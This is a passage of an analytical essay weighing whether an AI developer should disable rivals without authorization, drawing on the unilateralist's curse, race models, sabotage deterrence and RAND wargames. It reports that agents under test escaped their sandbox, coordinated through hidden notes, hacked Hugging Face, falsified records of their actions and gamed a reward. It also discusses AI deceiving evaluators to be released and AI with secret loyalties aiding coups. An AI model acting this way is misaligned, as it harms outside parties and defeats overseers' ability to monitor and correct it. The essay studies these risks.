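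Yudkowsky could fairly say that nobody has met his challenge. One government has withdrawn its own money, but companies that pay for their own experiments and laboratories in other countries can continue. The withdrawal also took a pandemic that many American politicians blamed on a laboratory. Someone more hopeful could answer that an executive needed only one signature to suspend research that had gone on for years, three years after Wentworth cited the absence of a ban as a reason to expect so little of governments. Suspending federal funding for AI, though, would change almost nothing, because private companies pay for most frontier development themselves.

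### What officials did in 2026

Critch proposed that companies show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help bring in regulation. Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld it from general release and gave it to selected operators of critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems first.

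This qualifies the earlier point about small leads, since a model only months ahead in general ability may still have a large advantage against software that nobody has fixed. Anthropic chose to use that advantage for defence. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* observed that no regulator could have required this choice and no government could have prevented the opposite one. Laws in California and New York required disclosure but gave officials no power to halt a release, and bills on frontier AI had repeatedly stalled in Congress. The article proposed letting regulators pause a model before its release, but this would not cover our imaginary developer, which could disable its rivals without releasing anything.

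The White House still intervened within weeks. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Officials had no specific legal authority to block the model and no fixed threshold for doing so, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The officials seem to have worried partly that the model would reach the wrong hands and partly that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government.

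In late July, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count in which the signatories included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Soares found the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of disaster, somebody would close it immediately.

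OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned and wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a further dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In November, KSL reported that the administration was still encouraging AI companies to police themselves.

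A supporter of Critch could find this encouraging. Within weeks of a company showing a frightening capability, an administration whose officials had regularly dismissed AI regulation was trying to control access to the model. By the end of September, the two leading powers had agreed to talk, and several of the largest companies had accepted outside auditors, at least on paper. Employees and companies had asked for rules that would bind their own work. This is more than Wentworth or Yudkowsky expected in 2022, and even Chesterman notes signs that cybersecurity worries after Mythos were changing the political calculation.

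Someone who expects governments to be too slow can also find support in these months. Just under six months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the accord, which is as long as our developer's entire lead. In that time the US government produced a request without legal force, restrictions on foreign access to two models, a promise to talk and an agreement that any company can ignore. If METR is right, Anthropic made progress over the same period that would have taken about a year at the old rate. The demonstration also made the government want the model for itself.

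The pessimists' account of what governments achieved in 2026 is more accurate, but the year was a poor test of what governments could achieve. Nobody asked an official for permission to do anything as drastic as disabling a rival's chips, so the year provides little evidence about *q*. The company giving the demonstration was also in an open dispute with the government that had to respond, whereas Critch's plan depends on trust. It is hard to tell how much of the movement after July came from demonstrations and how much from the break-in. If the break-in mattered more, the year fits Chesterman's view that institutions change after something has gone wrong.

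### Measuring the wait and the lead

The length of the wait is the easiest part of the model to measure. A government could run an exercise in which a company reports, without warning, that it has a system able to disable every rival, and then time how long officials take to check the claim and decide. If they took ten days, delay would be a weak reason for acting without authorization, and anyone who still favored doing so would have to argue that officials might refuse. If they were still disputing who was in charge after four months, supporters of authorization would have to admit that waiting for it could use up most of a developer's lead. Officials would probably decide faster in the exercise than in a real case, because nobody taking part would have money or power to lose.

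Leads are harder to measure because the most advanced models are private. Evaluators inside several laboratories could give the same secret tests to unreleased models and publish only the gaps, in months and in ability. A steady lead of four months or more, with a modest difference in ability, would weaken the case for acting alone, since the leader would have some time to seek authorization and too little power to act without it. The case would be stronger if the gap in ability grew quickly while the lead stayed at a few weeks. To tell whether research is accelerating across companies or only at the leader, each company could also report how much of its research budget goes to computing rather than people, and how its researchers divide their time between doing the work and supervising AI that does it.

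## Whether self-appointed actors would judge well

A developer that acts without permission trusts its own judgement that the act will do more good than harm. Even if it means well and judges about as accurately as anyone else, letting it decide alone can be dangerous when several developers are in the same position, because the one with the most favourable view of acting will be the one that acts.

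In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for well-meaning actors to take an action too often when any one of them can take it alone. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases them.

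### The curse and its mirror image

In the model, *N* actors care only about the common good, and each goes ahead if it thinks the act has positive value. Each actor's estimate is the true value, *V*, plus a random error that is independent of the others' errors and as likely to be positive as negative. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*, an actor mistakes a harmful act for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one actor does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

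If an act has a true value of −1, and a developer's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a developer who acts whenever the estimate is positive will wrongly go ahead 15.9 per cent of the time. If five such developers judge independently, at least one goes ahead 57.8 per cent of the time, although none is more careless than a developer judging alone. With ten developers the figure is 82 per cent.

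These numbers depend on how large the errors are compared with the harm. If the true value were −3, five developers would go wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, because hardly anyone would mistake such a harmful act for a good one. A pivotal act has enormous stakes, but errors in judging it are probably enormous too, so the stakes do not give the same protection. Informed estimates of the danger it is meant to prevent range from about 10 per cent to over 90 per cent.

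Now suppose the act is good, with a true value of +1, and all five developers must consent. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 57.8 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess does not, so he stays dead. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block most resolutions, though some of their vetoes serve national interests and would not be prevented by better information.

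A majority vote does much better in both cases. It goes wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong, which happens 3.1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. But AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. In the middle column below, a mistake that all five share accounts for half the variance in each estimate.

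| Rule, and the error it risks | Independent errors | Half shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five may act, and the act is harmful | 57.8% | 41% | 15.9% |
| All five must consent, and the act is good | 57.8% | 41% | 15.9% |
| Three of five decide, in either case | 3.1% | 11% | 15.9% |

Shared errors make unilateral action less dangerous, because five developers who always make the same mistake pose no more risk than one. Shared errors also make a vote less useful. A developer that consulted four competitors with the same assumptions would get much less protection than one would expect from the 3.1 per cent figure, and might learn more from people who tend to be wrong about different things.

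The table leaves out the main advantage of letting anyone act, which is that a good act is unlikely to be missed. If the act is good and the developers' errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks missing the one act that could save the world is far worse than committing a needless one might therefore accept the unilateralist's curse.

### Remedies and tests

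Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. One way they suggest is for actors to share their data and reasoning, although this takes time and may spread dangerous information. They also suggest that each actor consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If good and bad acts are equally common and estimates are very noisy, a single actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the act's value to be above zero. In their example, the threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four.

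Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, so the paper also suggests that actors defer to the group even while they still disagree with it. Even letting the tallest actor decide would remove the bias towards acting. More sensibly, actors could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go.

It isn't obvious that any of this applies to our imaginary developer, which is the only one able to act. Its rivals lack the system, so the developer can't infer from their inaction that they considered the plan and rejected it. But if the developer declines, the next company to catch up will face the same choice a few months later, and then the one after that. Several people inside one company may also each be able to give the order. One careful developer's restraint therefore does little to prevent a harmful act unless all the others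 refuse too.

The remedies are also harder to apply than they seem. A vote among those able to act excludes anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to build, which biases the result towards acting. Deferring to national law moves the problem from companies to countries, because the government most in favour of the plan will be the one to allow it. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar weakness because it lets each member state act on its own reading of the evidence.

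Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people, along with three supplementary studies. They gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play economic games. Participants shared a goal but had different information. They often imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes kept them from acting when it seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

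That last finding supports leaving the decision to a developer, because a developer would be one of few actors and the stakes would be high. It may not apply to people who chose to start a company to build AGI, since they have already accepted more responsibility than most of us would. Fear of blame is also a poor substitute for judgement, because it holds people back from good acts as well as bad ones, and it may not hold back somebody who believes everyone will die unless they act.

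*A rationale for unanimity in committees* reports that earlier theory and experiments had established that unanimity is a poor way to pool what committee members know, but it argues for an exception when members have a personal stake in how they vote. Under majority rule, they can leave the uncomfortable vote to others, whereas unanimity makes everyone equally responsible. Governments deciding whether to let a company disable foreign computers would have such stakes. Unanimity might therefore encourage them to share information honestly, but a government that expects to lose from the act could still veto it.

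*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that past societies might not have done better by following their principle of conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them. AI companies are not too deferential, so that benefit would not carry over to them.

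Past societies could also survive many mistakes. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials are there to catch any harm. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most where society has no such protection, as with extreme risks, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He expected future AI to be all three. If someone disabled the world's AI chips overnight, there would be no later trials to catch the harm.

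### What the developer would have to know

The model represents judgement as a single number with some error, but the developer would have to judge three separate things correctly: whether its system is aligned, how far behind its rivals are, and what they would do with such a system.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar decision in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which started the British bomb project, according to Bostrom and colleagues. Rotblat was an expert with good motives, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project.

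Fear can make such errors more likely to lead to action. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AGI race in which the size of the possible catastrophe does not affect an ordinary competitor's choice to lead or follow, because the competitor would suffer the same loss either way. But a developer that believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's is more willing to go first the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose two developers each believe that their own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and their rival's only 60 per cent. At least one of them is wrong about whose is safer, but both will hurry more the worse they think a catastrophe would be.

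The developer may also be wrong about its own system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers why people might deploy an AI that would seek power against their wishes. The AI may have deceived them during training or testing, or they may know there is some risk but expect to contain it. Our developer would be especially vulnerable to deception, because it would probably have to consult the system about the plan. Its engineers couldn't check by hand how a superhuman attack on thousands of networks would unfold, and a misaligned system could give whatever answer would get it released.

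A second opinion from another AI might not help much. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that organisations relying on the same AI adviser come to make the same decisions and overlook the same things. If the developer and the officials reviewing its request used closely related models, their situation would be closer to the right-hand column of the table, where a vote is no better than one developer's opinion.

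### What OpenAI knew about its agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates for what the company noticed:

- 8 to 13 May: During training, an agent tried to reach the internet through the internal service that supplied software to agents. Others began leaving each other notes there.
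- Around 26 May: Agents got online through a flaw in the service. An internal team saw one using the notes, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: After an outage, staff found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service and took it offline. The leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp the significance of the notes.
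- 7 July: Cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents were online again the next day.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 17 July: A day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

Hugging Face had therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI took about ten weeks after the agents first tried to reach the internet to understand what they were doing, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI's training may have made matters worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received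 a reward for success.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents also worked on ways to falsify records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small-scale falsification. A developer that used such records to decide whether its system was trustworthy would be relying partly on what the system had chosen to show it.

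In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Anthropic's disclosure came on 30 July and concerned tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Nobody at these companies was trying to stabilise the world or disable a rival, so we can't infer from the incidents how a developer would judge a plan to do so. Its leaders would presumably give such a plan far more attention than on-call staff give a routine test. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But that finding offers limited reassurance here, because an AI that refuses to attack computers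 can't disable the world's chips, so the developer would have to remove similar safeguards itself.

The evidence on outside judgement is mixed too. The dates above come from OpenAI alone because the investigators' remit did not cover its response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". One investigator later described the attack as a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

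An official who approved a plan in June on the developer's word would have relied on the developer's mistaken beliefs about its agents. An inspection might have corrected those beliefs, but a thorough one takes time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months. The incident therefore supports having inspectors in place beforehand more than it supports asking permission at the last minute.

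### Cover for people who want control

Every actor considered so far has meant well. A norm that excuses unauthorized action by people with good intentions also helps people who lack them, because they can claim to have them. A sincere developer might prepare in secret, disable every rival and announce that there had been no time to seek authorization, and somebody planning to seize power would do the same.

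*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why advanced AI could make such a seizure easier. People who take power by force have usually needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. AI systems could also have secret loyalties that persist after armies and governments adopt them, or a few people could keep the best capabilities for themselves. Our developer would meet this last condition, however good its intentions, because it already has exclusive access to a system able to overpower everyone else.

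Soares expected people competent enough to solve alignment to be willing to give up power, but outsiders would have no reliable way to check.

A strict norm can hinder people who want power even if they ignore it themselves, because they need help from others who may follow it. The usual reply, that such people ignore norms anyway and so a strict norm restrains only the conscientious, overlooks these helpers. An engineer ordered to disable the world's chips, for example, can't be sure of the chief executive's motive. The engineer would have to judge that motive under a norm that allows well-meant acts, but would only have to ask who authorized the order under one that forbids acting without authorization.

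Invented numbers help test the reply. Suppose that 100 leaders could give such an order, that 20 of them want control, and that staff can't tell which. Under a permissive norm, staff go along 80 per cent of the time, producing 64 well-meant acts and 16 seizures of power. Under a strict norm, they go along 20 per cent of the time, producing 16 well-meant acts and 4 seizures. The strict norm prevents 12 seizures and loses 48 well-meant acts, some of them misjudged. It is the better norm if a seizure is more than four times as bad as losing an average well-meant act. But if the leaders who want control no longer need their staff, all 20 can seize power under either norm, and the strict norm loses the 48 well-meant acts without preventing any seizures.

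The reply therefore becomes more accurate as AI replaces people. Davidson and his co-authors would respond by building the restraint into the systems. They want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit it for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several parties. Such measures offer no better way to tell a saviour from a usurper than the engineer has. A system that reliably refused to help a chief executive overpower other institutions would also refuse our developer, even if the developer was right.

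Asking for authorization does not remove the danger of a seizure of power, because the authority may want power too. Davidson and his co-authors count heads of state and military officials among those who might stage a coup. A president could approve the developer's plan and then keep the system. Agreement among the leading companies may be no safer. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, acknowledges that teaching people to conform could help groups that are already too powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which is less dangerous to everyone else if any boss might walk out.

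An honest authority can also be a worse judge than a developer. Suppose five officials decide by majority, and their errors are independent but twice as large as a developer's because they know less about AI. For the act with a true value of −1, the majority is wrong 17.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one developer deciding alone. This is still far better than leaving five developers each free to act alone. Whether officials improve the decision therefore depends on how much they understand and on how many others could act without them.

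### Testing judgement before an emergency

Before each outside evaluation, companies could record what they expect their unreleased system to do and how far behind they think their rivals are. Officials and independent researchers could make the same predictions from the same information. The case for leaving the decision to developers would be stronger if they were clearly more accurate and did not consistently overrate their own safety. If their errors mostly ran in one direction, or all the companies missed the same things, that case would be weaker, as would the case for letting the companies vote among themselves.

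In a harder test, outsiders would hide a harmful objective in models, and the developer's staff would have a week to decide which models they would trust with a dangerous task. Investigations of real incidents could provide similar evidence if they covered what METR wants, including whether agents deceived people and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. Developers that repeatedly trusted the wrong model would have little claim to act on their own assessment, even when time was short.

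Officials need their own test, with a mix of sound and flawed plans, some submitted by people pretending to have good motives. If the officials rejected most of the sound plans or approved most of those submitted under false pretenses, supporters of authorization would have to look for a better body or accept that seeking this one's approval adds risk.

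## How rivals respond to the intention

By the time the imaginary developer has to choose, its rivals may have known for years what it would do with a powerful enough system. If that knowledge makes them hurry or attack, the hazard rate rises before the developer has asked or done anything. Critch described how this might happen but not how large the effect would be. A formal model of AI races, a theory of sabotage between states and some role-playing exercises give some indication of its size.

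### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

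A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage equal to the skill gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams.

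Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, each team knows the other's capability, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader is very careful, the runner-up can overtake it by taking more risk. The leader therefore cuts its safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the runner-up, which happens when *s* equals the lead divided by *e*. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If enmity rises to 1 and the teams' capabilities stay the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

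Averaging over all possible leads gives the bottom row of this table. The other rows come from the paper's formulas for teams that know less, again with µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

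A declared plan to stop all rivals would mainly raise enmity. A rival would be disappointed to lose to a company that let it carry on, but if the winner wrecked its data centres, it would also lose its business and its say over what happens next. When two teams know each other's capability, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 adds 25 percentage points of risk, averaged over all possible leads. The hypothetical plan discussed earlier, which had a one in ten chance of being carried out, reduced the risk by only 2.5 points on average.

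That comparison depends heavily on µ. If skill matters twenty times as much as in the worked case, the same rise in enmity adds only about 2.4 points, and the plan roughly breaks even. Nobody has measured µ or enmity for AI development.

The number of teams might change too. A government that was content to watch may start its own project once it hears that the winner intends to disable everyone else. At full enmity, with all capabilities known, a third team raises the risk from 67 to 75 per cent. The number of teams could also fall if frightened laboratories merged, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend to reduce the danger.

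A declared plan gives rivals a strong reason to find out how close the developer is, which the plan doesn't reveal. In the model, teams are usually safer not knowing each other's progress, because a team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and can see another team close behind. A developer could keep both its progress and its plan secret, though Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* adds that public talk of a winner-take-all contest may hinder cooperation. That criticism would apply to people who debate pivotal acts openly, even if they never build anything.

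The model leaves out several things that matter here. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every team the same payoff in a disaster. The model also gives every team the same enmity, whereas a plan to attack rivals would frighten them without making the planner like them any less. Most importantly, the modeled race ends when the first team builds AI, so it excludes the danger that a pivotal act is meant to remove, which is that a careless team finishes second. The model can therefore be used to estimate the harm of such a plan but not its benefit.

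### Sabotage before the act

Governments can also respond by sabotaging the leader's machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would do this to any rival that made a bid for dominance through AI. If the rival lost control of its system, everyone's survival would be at stake, and if it kept control, everyone else would be at its mercy. A government therefore has a reason to stop the project even without knowing whether the AI is aligned. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

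"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating attacks. A government would begin by spying on a project's staff and their messages. It might then tamper with the training data so that the finished AI performs poorly, attack the cooling or power supply openly, and finally fire missiles at the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. As a precedent, the paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

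A project preparing a pivotal act fits their description of a target almost exactly, because it intends to be able to stop everyone else. They expect a project to be disabled if even one rival finds the risk unacceptable, so the unilateralist's curse applies to the saboteurs as well. If, to use invented numbers, four governments are able to attack and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one does is 59 per cent.

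Such attacks could hurt the developer well before its big decision. Spies who copied the model would wipe out the developer's six-month lead. Tampering meant to weaken the AI might also make it less safe in ways that the engineers' tests don't catch.

A developer would still face this danger if its own government approved the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the project most likely to provoke an attack is a state-backed "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission has suggested and which would have full domestic approval. China would be reacting to the threat, even if the project was authorized. Authorization would help only if it came from the states that could carry out the sabotage, or if those states could at least inspect the project.

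Hendrycks and his co-authors see the threat of sabotage as mostly good, because it might postpone superintelligence and discourage reckless projects while states work out how to verify one another's behaviour. On that view, a known plan for a pivotal act could lead to a stalemate in which the risk from AI falls while the risk of war rises. But a government that wrecks a foreign laboratory based on its own reading of the evidence has no more authorization than a developer carrying out a pivotal act would.

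### Doubts about sabotage, and RAND on preventive war

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates the claim that MAIM is already the default from the claim that people should try to strengthen it. Only the first claim is relevant to whether the developer becomes a target. The article also suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. If so, an agreement between Washington and Beijing might leave out the country with the strongest motive for sabotage.

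Outsiders may well be unable to detect such a project. Satellite photographs can show a huge data centre but not whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors want inspections. A few executives might know the plan and never write it down. If OpenAI needed about ten weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, a foreign intelligence service could easily miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

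The threat also has to be believable. Bombing an American data centre means attacking a nuclear power. Capability rises a little with each model, so a cautious government could keep waiting for better evidence until it was too late. Cyberattacks carry less risk but may only delay the work for a few months. These weaknesses would encourage a developer to think it could get away with preparing.

Escalation is the most worrying problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. It also says that covert attacks are attractive because training runs often fail on their own. But this means an ordinary failure can look like sabotage, and a government that expects sabotage may retaliate for a software bug. Physical attacks on data centres have already happened. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates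 and Bahrain in March 2026, but this was during an existing conflict with the United States, so it is weak evidence about whether a government would start a conflict over AI.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, calls MAIM compelling but rejects its reliance on threats of preventive war. He prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Another RAND paper proposes "AGI Rideout", under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to knock out and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and suggests that cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

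In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. They set out a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack. The newsletter Import AI summarised the paper's answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It added that explaining to policymakers how much AI could change the world may be responsible, but may also make an attack more likely.

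This is also a problem for Critch's plan of demonstrations, because a frightened official may consider sabotage instead of regulation. Seeking authorization therefore carries some of the same risk as planning to act without it, although an offer of inspection could reduce the fear, which a secret plan can't do.

### What people do in simulations

Nobody has watched a real government face this choice, so several groups have studied it through role-playing games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* over four years. Players take the parts of governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The facilitators concluded that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that players found it hard to align corporate and national interests. Some players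 attacked whoever was ahead or broke agreements.

These lessons fit Critch's predictions, but the games' designers had already decided how dangerous advanced AI would be and how much harm rushing would do. When a player races and meets disaster, the result partly reflects the designers' beliefs. Facilitators may also remember the dramatic games better than the dull ones.

RAND's exercises simulate a meeting of the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the version closest to this report's question. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company said it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

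Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage more seriously considered options that might undermine stability between the two powers, and favoured aggressive responses that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Fear of coming second may thus weaken authorization inside the governments that the developer would ask for it.

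In this scenario, China had not threatened to disable anyone, but a budget and a deadline were enough to make some players consider destabilising steps. A declared plan to stop all rivals might provoke many more people to take such steps, or it might add little because the most fearful players had already made up their minds. We can't tell which from six runs of one scenario without a comparison group.

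We can't get a reliable frequency from them either. Even if the six groups were a fair sample and had all made the same decision, we couldn't rule out that four in ten similar groups would decide differently. RAND has run other scenarios too, including four sessions on what it calls a "robot insurgency". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, but those concerned a virus made with AI rather than a race.

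Experts probably make better players than students would, but they are still a poor guide to how real leaders would act. They know that nobody will die and that they won't lose an election. People who agree to spend a day on an AGI exercise have probably thought about AGI more than most ministers have. In RAND's sessions they also play only the American side, so the exercises provide little evidence about how officials in Beijing would respond to an American company's plan. Girven writes that the purpose of RAND's series is preparedness rather than prediction.

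### Would they race anyway?

One of Critch's commenters replied that rivals already race for money and power. If so, a developer's plan to stop them all does little to change how fast they move, and the developer may as well prepare to make good use of its system.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the strategic view behind this reply, which is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. On that view, a rival's intentions can't change anyone's choice. The paper argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, which would make no sense if opponents had already decided to race. If a country would hold back as long as it was confident that others were holding back, learning of a plan to overpower it would destroy that confidence.

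*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* supports the reply only in part. Its players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The danger of an irreversible mistake ordinarily makes waiting valuable, but in this model the prospect of coming second cancels much of that value. A plan to disable the losers makes second place worse, so it should speed up the race unless second place is already about as bad as it can be. Similarly, in the two-team case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 6 points of risk and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds nearly 4, so a plan still does some harm among bitter rivals, though less.

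The founding of the leading laboratories gives some evidence of what drives them. DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI in 2010, when they had no serious competitor. OpenAI's founders did have a rival in mind. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Both emails became public because of Musk's later legal dispute with OpenAI.

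Google had announced no plan to disable anyone, but suspicion of what a winner might do still helped create a competitor. This is good evidence for Critch's view that fear produces races, though it also suggests that rivals will assume the worst even without a declared plan.

Money explains other decisions better. Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022 because ChatGPT threatened its search business. In 2023 Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety, told potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. Neither company was responding to a threat against its computers. These documents have their own bias, because founders trying to attract recruits and raise billions of dollars have reason to describe a large prize.

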